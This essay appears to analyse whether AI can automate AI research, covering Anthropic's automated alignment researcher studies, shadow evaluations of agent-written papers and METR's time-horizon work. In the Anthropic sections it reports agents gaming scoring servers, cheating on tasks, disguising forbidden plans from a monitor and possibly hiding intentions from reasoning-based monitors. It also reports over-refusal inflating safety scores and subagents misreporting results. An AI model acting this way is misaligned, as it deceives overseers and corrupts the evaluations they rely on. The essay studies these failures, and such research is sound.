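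Certainty about results matters most when nearly all attempts fail. The model failed on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but false proofs cannot pass Lean, so those failures wasted only computing time. Suppose a company tests 4,000 changes to its training recipe and 372 of them really help. If chance makes 5% of the others look helpful, the company will have about 181 false gains alongside the real ones, even if it detects every real gain. Repeating the 553 apparently successful tests would cut the false gains to about nine, so a company can remove most of the uncertainty by running more tests, at least at small scale.

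### Who defines the goal

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that a company has to define a metric before AI can improve it, and that defining it is most of the difficulty. Patel thinks good metrics already exist. Error on held-out text measures progress in pretraining, and broader tests could include how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He also points out that general improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

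Wu also argued that the data and training environments largely define a good metric. Patel's answer is Han's study, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and found better ways to generate synthetic text, neither of which required expertise in other fields. This answer is good for pretraining but weaker for post-training, where companies still hire specialists to define success in their own professions.

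Salvaggio doubts that success on checkable tasks is good evidence of the other abilities self-improvement would need. A model trained on such tasks may still be unable to produce new training signals, or to notice when an old one has stopped being useful. Salvaggio also expects many copies of one model to converge on the same tasks if nobody redirects them. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes show that such copies can do useful work together when someone gives them a goal, but they provide little evidence about what the copies would choose to work on by themselves.

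Two months before his essay, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten what technical obstacle was most likely to prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might excel at everything people can turn into a benchmark and still fall short in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already carries over to other tasks to some extent. Schulman pointed to the models' poor judgment and limited ability to check their own work. A model can write far more code than a person, but this does not necessarily make its user 100 times as productive.

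According to 张's summary for a Chinese financial news site, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), the conversation later turned to who sets the goals. Schulman expects that the last job left to humans will be deciding what people want, even if AI does all the technical work. He noted that post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in so many situations. O'Neill distinguished research with a clear, measurable aim from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the aim beforehand. He gave the origin of GPT as an example. DeepMind had been trying to solve intelligence through games, while Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train models to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill thinks Radford's choice came from human intuition, and that no amount of optimising for the earlier goal would have led to it.

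Patel's broader metrics are a partial answer. If a company had been scoring its systems on many kinds of task, including language, an early text predictor might have stood out. But someone would have had to train one first, and a team judged on game scores had little reason to. Millidge sees the central challenge of recursive self-improvement as getting AI to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set a new goal without going off course. In mathematics, people were still setting the goals in October.

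According to 张, all three found it credible that AI could make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years.

### How much of the inference survives

Patel's argument is convincing for work with a trusted metric and fairly cheap experiments, such as filtering data or making training more efficient. The October results show that a model can fail nine times out of ten and still produce a great deal of valuable work if the check is good. AI research could use many attempts by agents in the same way, though each attempt would cost more and promising experiments would have to be repeated.

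The argument is weaker for research that needs a new goal. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different, and that good ideas will become more valuable relative to execution. If so, companies could automate most of the work in an AI project and still rely on people to decide which projects to start.

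Patel's dates are the least secure part of his argument. Even if a model can solve decades-old problems in hours, AI research can still be held up for months by a large training run, and the mathematical results don't show how much such delays would slow it. His forecast for 2030 also assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up the research that follows. A better training recipe could do that, but the October proofs are almost no evidence of how large the effect would be, because people chose the problems and the model didn't have to improve itself to solve them.

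## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, whose work is scored by a number

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which agents did AI research instead of mathematics. People chose the problem and set up a program to score each attempt. The agents then came up with ideas, wrote the code, trained models and decided what to try next. The studies are therefore a fairly direct test of whether AI does well on research that has a metric and cheap experiments, as Patel expects. Neither team reports training its agents specifically for this work, so the results also give some idea of how far Claude models' general training carries over to research.

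### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that do the work better than they can. Researchers can study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. A teacher model with half a billion weights labelled the training examples, and a student model with 4 billion weights learned from those labels, including the wrong ones. The aim was to find a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher.

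The score is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time, and the student would do so 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. The gap is 20 points. If the student reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points and scores 0.25. In general, the score is

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy with the teacher's labels and *c* is its accuracy with correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no lasting harm.

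Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over the task. Each had its own workspace and the code for the human-tuned methods, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, but agents could send predictions to a separate server for scoring as many times as they needed.

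The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another was to change how much each training example counts.

The agents' best score was 0.97, after five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. In the example above, this would be an accuracy of 79.4%, against 64.6% for the best human-tuned method. The comparison is uneven, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they also had only about a seventh of the agents' time.

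Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, combined this with the student's own initial guesses, and scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They also found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, so people could supervise the work in practice.

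The starting directions mattered a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as much as the human-tuned methods. More detailed guidance made the results worse. In smaller development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did badly because they ran full experiments without first testing doubtful assumptions in a small experiment.

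### How far to trust the 0.97

The agents could make unlimited submissions and so fit their methods to the test set, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge was no longer a fully independent check. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation.

Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction on one question and resubmitting. A rise or fall in the score showed whether the new or old answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about. A submission limit would have stopped such tricks only if it were as strict as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

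The researchers had prepared two other tasks, which involved judging whether maths answers and code were correct. In the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but none of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks. Some shortcuts in the maths and coding data also worked on test questions from a different source, which the researchers had included to catch methods that were too specialised.

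A better test applied two methods that agents had developed on the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting only their settings. The better method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. At least one method therefore worked beyond the dataset it was developed on.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results then "vanished in production", but one attempt is weak evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic's post describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one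 that scored 0.78. The method relies on the larger model's own preferences, and they suspect that their way of reading those preferences was too crude. They report no such trial of the method that scored 0.97, so its value for commercial models is unknown.

### Ten faults to reduce

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents, this time running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to design training that would reduce a known fault in a small open model. The study covered ten faults, each measured by three to five benchmarks.

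The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closes. A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. The scoring program combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents can't succeed by working only on the easy ones.

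| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best accepted method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
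| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

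The percentages don't show which faults are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks differ and, for each fault, the researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the research on a fault. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to run the training. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working toward but never saw the questions.

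The researchers kept one further benchmark for each fault completely hidden. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. Methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the agents' methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the resulting conversation. Models trained with these methods did better than untrained models in almost every comparison.

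This success depended on using several benchmarks at once. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked toward a single benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three benchmarks they had not worked toward.

### The comparison with people

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

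Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, each picked from about 150 attempts. The human figure is the average of six proposals, good and bad, from people who couldn't see a result and try again. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only about 20%. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

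The best human and agent methods for reducing deception shared a central idea: train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. But only the agents had the chance to test variations. A fairer contest would give people the same scoring program and number of attempts, although agents would probably still be much cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

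Chen and colleagues then gave the agents human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. This seems to conflict with the first study, where starting directions helped so much, probably because all the agents in the second study could read a survey of earlier research and so already had plenty of human ideas. The agents relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

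### What the score missed

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports, in the appendices to its first version, that the agents' winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten faults. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. These methods still passed the check on general ability, because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The first version described the methods as preserving general capability, and the revised version changed this to "largely preserving".

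A model can also score better on safety by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest score among methods that passed every check was 21.6, compared with 48.0 among rejected methods. The method that scored 48.0 was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, which was a reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. The researchers had anticipated this problem and added a check for it, without which the agents' search would have favoured a less useful model.

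A higher score didn't always mean safer behaviour either. For deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, Petri rated the untrained model 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two faults, so this may not be true in general, but it is a reason to doubt that the last gains in score improved safety much.

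A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods came from cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was itself a Claude model that read the agents' reasoning, so it could easily have missed an agent that kept its intentions out of that reasoning. Chen and colleagues don't think their agents were trying hard to avoid detection, but warn that later agents might.

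In the most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to reduce the ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but the usual procedure addresses many more faults than these ten, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score.

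A weaker model thus helped prepare a stronger one, which is closer to AI building its successor than anything in the mathematical results. However, the experiment did not test whether this made Opus 4.8 better at research, which recursive self-improvement would require.

### What people still did

People chose both questions. Weak-to-strong supervision was an established research problem, and the ten faults were well-known safety concerns. People also picked models on which progress was possible and experiments were quick. In the first study, no training run took longer than two hours.

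They then had to design scores that were hard to cheat. For the coding task, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty alone. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Agents in the first study still found shortcuts that nobody had expected.

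People also decided which results to believe. They disqualified entries, tested methods on new data and concluded that a half-point difference on Sonnet 4 was probably noise. Agents could help with this. The second study used models as monitors and judges, but people decided what those models should look for. Anthropic expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. The two studies support this for problems like these, where an agent can produce 150 methods in two days but people need to know which improvements are real.

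In principle, companies could train agents to design evaluations too, but feedback on new tests is slow. The two studies provide ready-made training tasks, with automatic scores, for the research that comes after an evaluation is designed. Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on these agents' logs, including all the failed attempts.

### Research without a measure

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Chen and colleagues add that measurable problems are safer to automate because doing so is less likely to produce the convincing but mistaken results that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. In the first version of their study, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revised version, they refer more cautiously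 to evaluations that the researchers specified beforehand. The revised wording is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks, and a flawed benchmark would have misled every agent working toward it.

Anthropic hopes that solving problems it can measure will help with those it can't. If agents find a weak-to-strong method that works in many fields, people could use it to train models to judge vaguer work, such as whether someone has planned a research project well. People would be the weak teacher, and the model would learn to judge better than they do. But calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct answers, and there is no agreed set of these for research plans, so Anthropic would have to assume that a method that worked on chat, maths and code also works on plans. Bowkis and colleagues call this approach generalisation. Their alternative is to improve the score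 itself, for example by breaking the work into parts that people can judge. They regard both as unsolved research problems.

Anthropic also suggests that agents may not need much research taste if they can try enough ideas. This is plausible when an experiment takes half an hour on one chip, since 150 of them take only 75 hours. But at $100,000 each, the upper estimate for Han's study of pretraining, 150 experiments would cost $15 million, and choosing the right ones would matter much more.

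Work on some alignment problems is likely to be hard to score. Chen and colleagues point out that serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and that new or very rare faults have no benchmark at all. They therefore worry that automated alignment research will progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. A company that automates whatever it can score could end up with more capable models before it has found reliable ways to make them safe.

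## Agents given the questions of unpublished papers, where no score exists

Anthropic's agents always had a score to raise. Most research papers start from a question instead, and the researchers have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the people who graded their work had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

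Other teams have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. This is a weak test because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

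Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for renting chips, its own virtual machine and access to the web. The agents had five days, and the researchers added a sixth when both reported that their papers weren't yet good enough. The agents could also have their drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper, or by three outside AI tools.

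The original researchers scored the results on the NeurIPS scale from 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median chance of 30% that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix, but the only such error was a bug in OpenClaw itself.

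### An alarm for a model's mistakes

The paper that scored 1 was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For example, a hospital might give it the records of past patients, including which of them had to return, and ask which new patients will return. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictions can get worse, and the hospital may not find out for months. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data changes harmlessly, such as when a laboratory switches units. The alarm also had to depend on a property specific to this kind of model, so that the same idea would work less well, or not at all, on an ordinary model.

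The agent did the engineering well. It surveyed earlier work, ran many experiments and provided code to reproduce every result. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Later, when a repeat of its experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

The agent's first ideas were also reasonable, and the original researchers said these ideas resembled their own early attempts. But the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with data it had artificially altered. It started with its most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly, so it was left with the least interesting one.

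The agent's worst mistake was drawing too broad a conclusion from its evidence. After failing to find a useful signal inside the model, it wrote a paper arguing that none existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". Six failed ideas don't rule out others, so the agent would have needed a theoretical reason why such signals can't help, or at least a much wider search.

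The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen recognised the method as a version of published work. The agent had compared it with its own reconstruction of a rival method, although the original code was public.

The agent had many chances to start again. Ten rounds of AI review each ended in a "Weak Reject", and in its final self-review the agent made almost the same point about the six failures as Nguyen did. It responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it never changed its approach after the first fourteen hours. It submitted the final draft with 59% of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge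 that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have encouraged it to present the failure as a finding.

The other project's question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. That agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, said the ideas "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. He did find one result surprising: training a model on the style of harmful answers didn't make it give harmful answers more broadly.

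Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or distorted results to make its paper more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported a result on five occasions, and the main agent caught it each time.

### How much two papers can show

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Several of the study's leaders, including Narayanan, are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement isn't imminent, which could have affected how they set up the experiment and read the logs. They acknowledge this, and they published the reviews and most of the other evidence. Bias probably doesn't explain the result, because some of the faults were obvious. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

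A more serious gap is that no person tried to answer the same questions in six days. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing. They helped set budgets they thought were enough for one question from each paper, but the scores still compare a week of an agent's work with the standard of a much longer human project. A good doctoral student might also have produced a rejected paper in six days, but the agents left more than half their money unspent, which a student probably would not have done.

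Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution, although it did test its ideas on data that had changed in the real world. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of them. Better reasoning does seem to help, since Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers in pilot runs.

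### Agents that keep to their first plan

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, found that agents that had a score were also reluctant to start over. The lack of a score may therefore not fully explain the same reluctance in the agents here, although it's easy to continue when nothing clearly shows that an approach is failing.

They examined 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench, a test that gives an agent ten hours on one chip to make a small base model better at a particular kind of task. They classed the agents' decisions about the learning method, data source and order of training stages as strategy, and everything else, such as fixing bugs and adjusting how fast the weights change, as execution.

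The agents were good at execution, but changed strategy in only 74 of the 3,557 cases where one training run followed another, or about 2%. Their first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually began by training all the model's weights on examples of good answers, while Codex usually trained only a small number of weights. Even on competition mathematics, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy more than 11% of the time.

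Lim and colleagues then tested what would make an agent reconsider. They had Claude Opus 4.6 train a model with 1.7 billion weights. In some runs it also had a notebook for recording results, a library of training advice, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. The percentages below are average scores over three runs, shown beside the scores of the version that the model's developers trained.

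| Test | Base model | Agent alone | Agent with help | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 11% | 65% | 77% | 89% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 5% | 32% | 63% | 66% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 0% | 3% | about 6% | 33% |

The agents with help used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens. On the competition problems, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents used the additional tokens for thinking, while the time and chips for training stayed the same. A model this small might need far more training to do well on such problems, so the result doesn't rule out gains from more computing for training.

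The main agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 about strategy. On the programming test, the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and the main agent wrote the code but never ran it.

A person could change this with one instruction. The researchers copied a run partway through, told the copy to switch to a specific strategy, and let it use the remaining time. The copy beat the original on all three tests, by up to 17 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. They tried this on one run per test and chose when to switch and which strategy to switch to, so the experiment shows that a better strategy was available, not that switching is usually right. Sticking to a plan will often be sensible when the agent has only ten hours.

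### Longer tasks with clear answers

METR's results look much more favourable to the agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

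A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates one. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The curve has the form

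*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about seven hours.

So a horizon of 27 hours measures how difficult the tasks are, by how long people take to do them. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours on any project, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, who may need far longer than a colleague who knows it well.

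The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such errors are hard to rule out because timing people on long tasks is expensive. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

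*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete therefore doesn't imply steady progress in underlying ability.

If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 500 hours in roughly 15 months. That is about three months of full-time work, on the scale of a conference paper. But METR designs these tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that a program can check whether the agent succeeded. On the TabPFN project, the agent also had to decide what would count as success, and it failed at that after doing the engineering without much trouble. Its failure is therefore compatible with METR's results. METR's earlier work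 also found that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

METR's November update also included some work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged that none of the designs were useful to them. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

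Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. A model's designs can get better and still not be good enough for METR to use. But this progress is weak evidence of when a model will meet METR's standard, which none has met yet. The judges were METR's own staff, who know what METR needs but may have a narrower idea of a useful test than other researchers.

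### Too hard to supervise, or too expensive?

People graded the agents' papers without much difficulty. Africa chose 4 and Nguyen chose 5 on a confidence scale from 1 to 5. METR's staff could tell that the test designs weren't useful. People can supervise all of this work, so the agents' failures could simply mean that companies have done too little training on it, and they don't show that such training is impossible.

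Some of the faults would be easy to train away because a program can detect them, for example by counting a paper's pages or checking how much of the budget is left. But an agent trained to use its budget could learn to waste it. The decision to start over can also be scored. Lim and colleagues suggest copying a run partway through, letting one copy continue and the other switch strategy, and rewarding whichever decision leads to the better result. If a ten-hour run on four chips splits in the middle, each comparison uses 40 chip-hours. A thousand comparisons would cost about $80,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A large company could easily afford this, though it is much slower than checking a proof and works only where the final result has a score.

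Judging whether the evidence supports a paper's conclusion takes an expert. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each review took a specialist days. A company that wanted 10,000 two-day reviews would pay $24 million for them at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid people in its study of alignment faults. Running the agents at $3,000 each would add $30 million, not counting the chips for their experiments. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the expense alone wouldn't rule this out.

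Finding the reviewers would be harder than finding the money, because 10,000 reviews would take about 90 years of full-time work by people who know the exact question well. The company would also need a supply of questions whose answers the model hasn't already seen. Nobody knows whether 10,000 reviews would be enough, or whether what a model learned from them would carry over to new questions.

AI reviewers would cost far less than experts, and in the shadow evaluations they raised many of the same criticisms. But they listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. It's also unclear whether the reviewers could recognise good work. The agents' own review process never accepted a draft, but since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would mix the agents' papers with strong human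 ones. Even a reviewer that passed might not be safe to train on, because models learn to produce whatever their graders score highly.

Human judgments aren't perfectly reliable either, especially about work that hasn't been done yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. To get consistent answers, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgments people felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So the model could still learn from people's judgments, but each judgment is noisy, and the ones kept were the easier cases.

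An agent that learned more from each judgment would need fewer of them. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could work out a judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scored attempts. The agents generally did better with more scores, although they tended not to use all the scores available. Fable 5 did best when scores were scarce but stopped improving at the highest limit, where it was only about as good as the older Opus 4.6. The judge was a model following a written rubric, which is probably easier to learn from than a panel of researchers who disagree.

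Nguyen didn't have to wait years to see that the TabPFN paper's main conclusion didn't follow. The faults that made the paper fail are therefore less subject to the common objection, described in the LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, that research taste takes too long to judge.

AI companies may also be able to collect expert judgments without hiring reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues designed their evaluation to resemble researchers handing whole projects to agents and deciding whether the results are useful. A company whose staff work this way gets a verdict on every project from an expert who knows the question and wants the answer. Those verdicts would be quicker and less careful than a conference review, but the company could use them for training at little extra cost. It would also get more of them as its researchers delegated more.

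## How much faster AI has made research at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers already hand a great deal of work to Claude. METR spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the company to find out whether this was making Anthropic's models improve faster. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason.

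Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews. The team also examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees use AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". However, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR worked from scores and records without trying the unreleased models itself.

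METR received free use of Claude but no payment. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because models go from failing nearly all of its questions to passing nearly all of them. METR instead used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the method notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

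The index uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who took different exams. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*. Software finds the values that best match all the known scores. In a simple version, a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should get 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and 27% on one with a difficulty of 160. If another model took only the harder benchmark and got 50%, its capability would be 160. Researchers can therefore compare models that never took the same test.

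The next step is to plot the models' capabilities against time and fit a line with one bend. The speed-up is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which redraws METR's graph, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. At that earlier rate, the progress Anthropic's models made in the year after October 2025 would have taken nearly two years.

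| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
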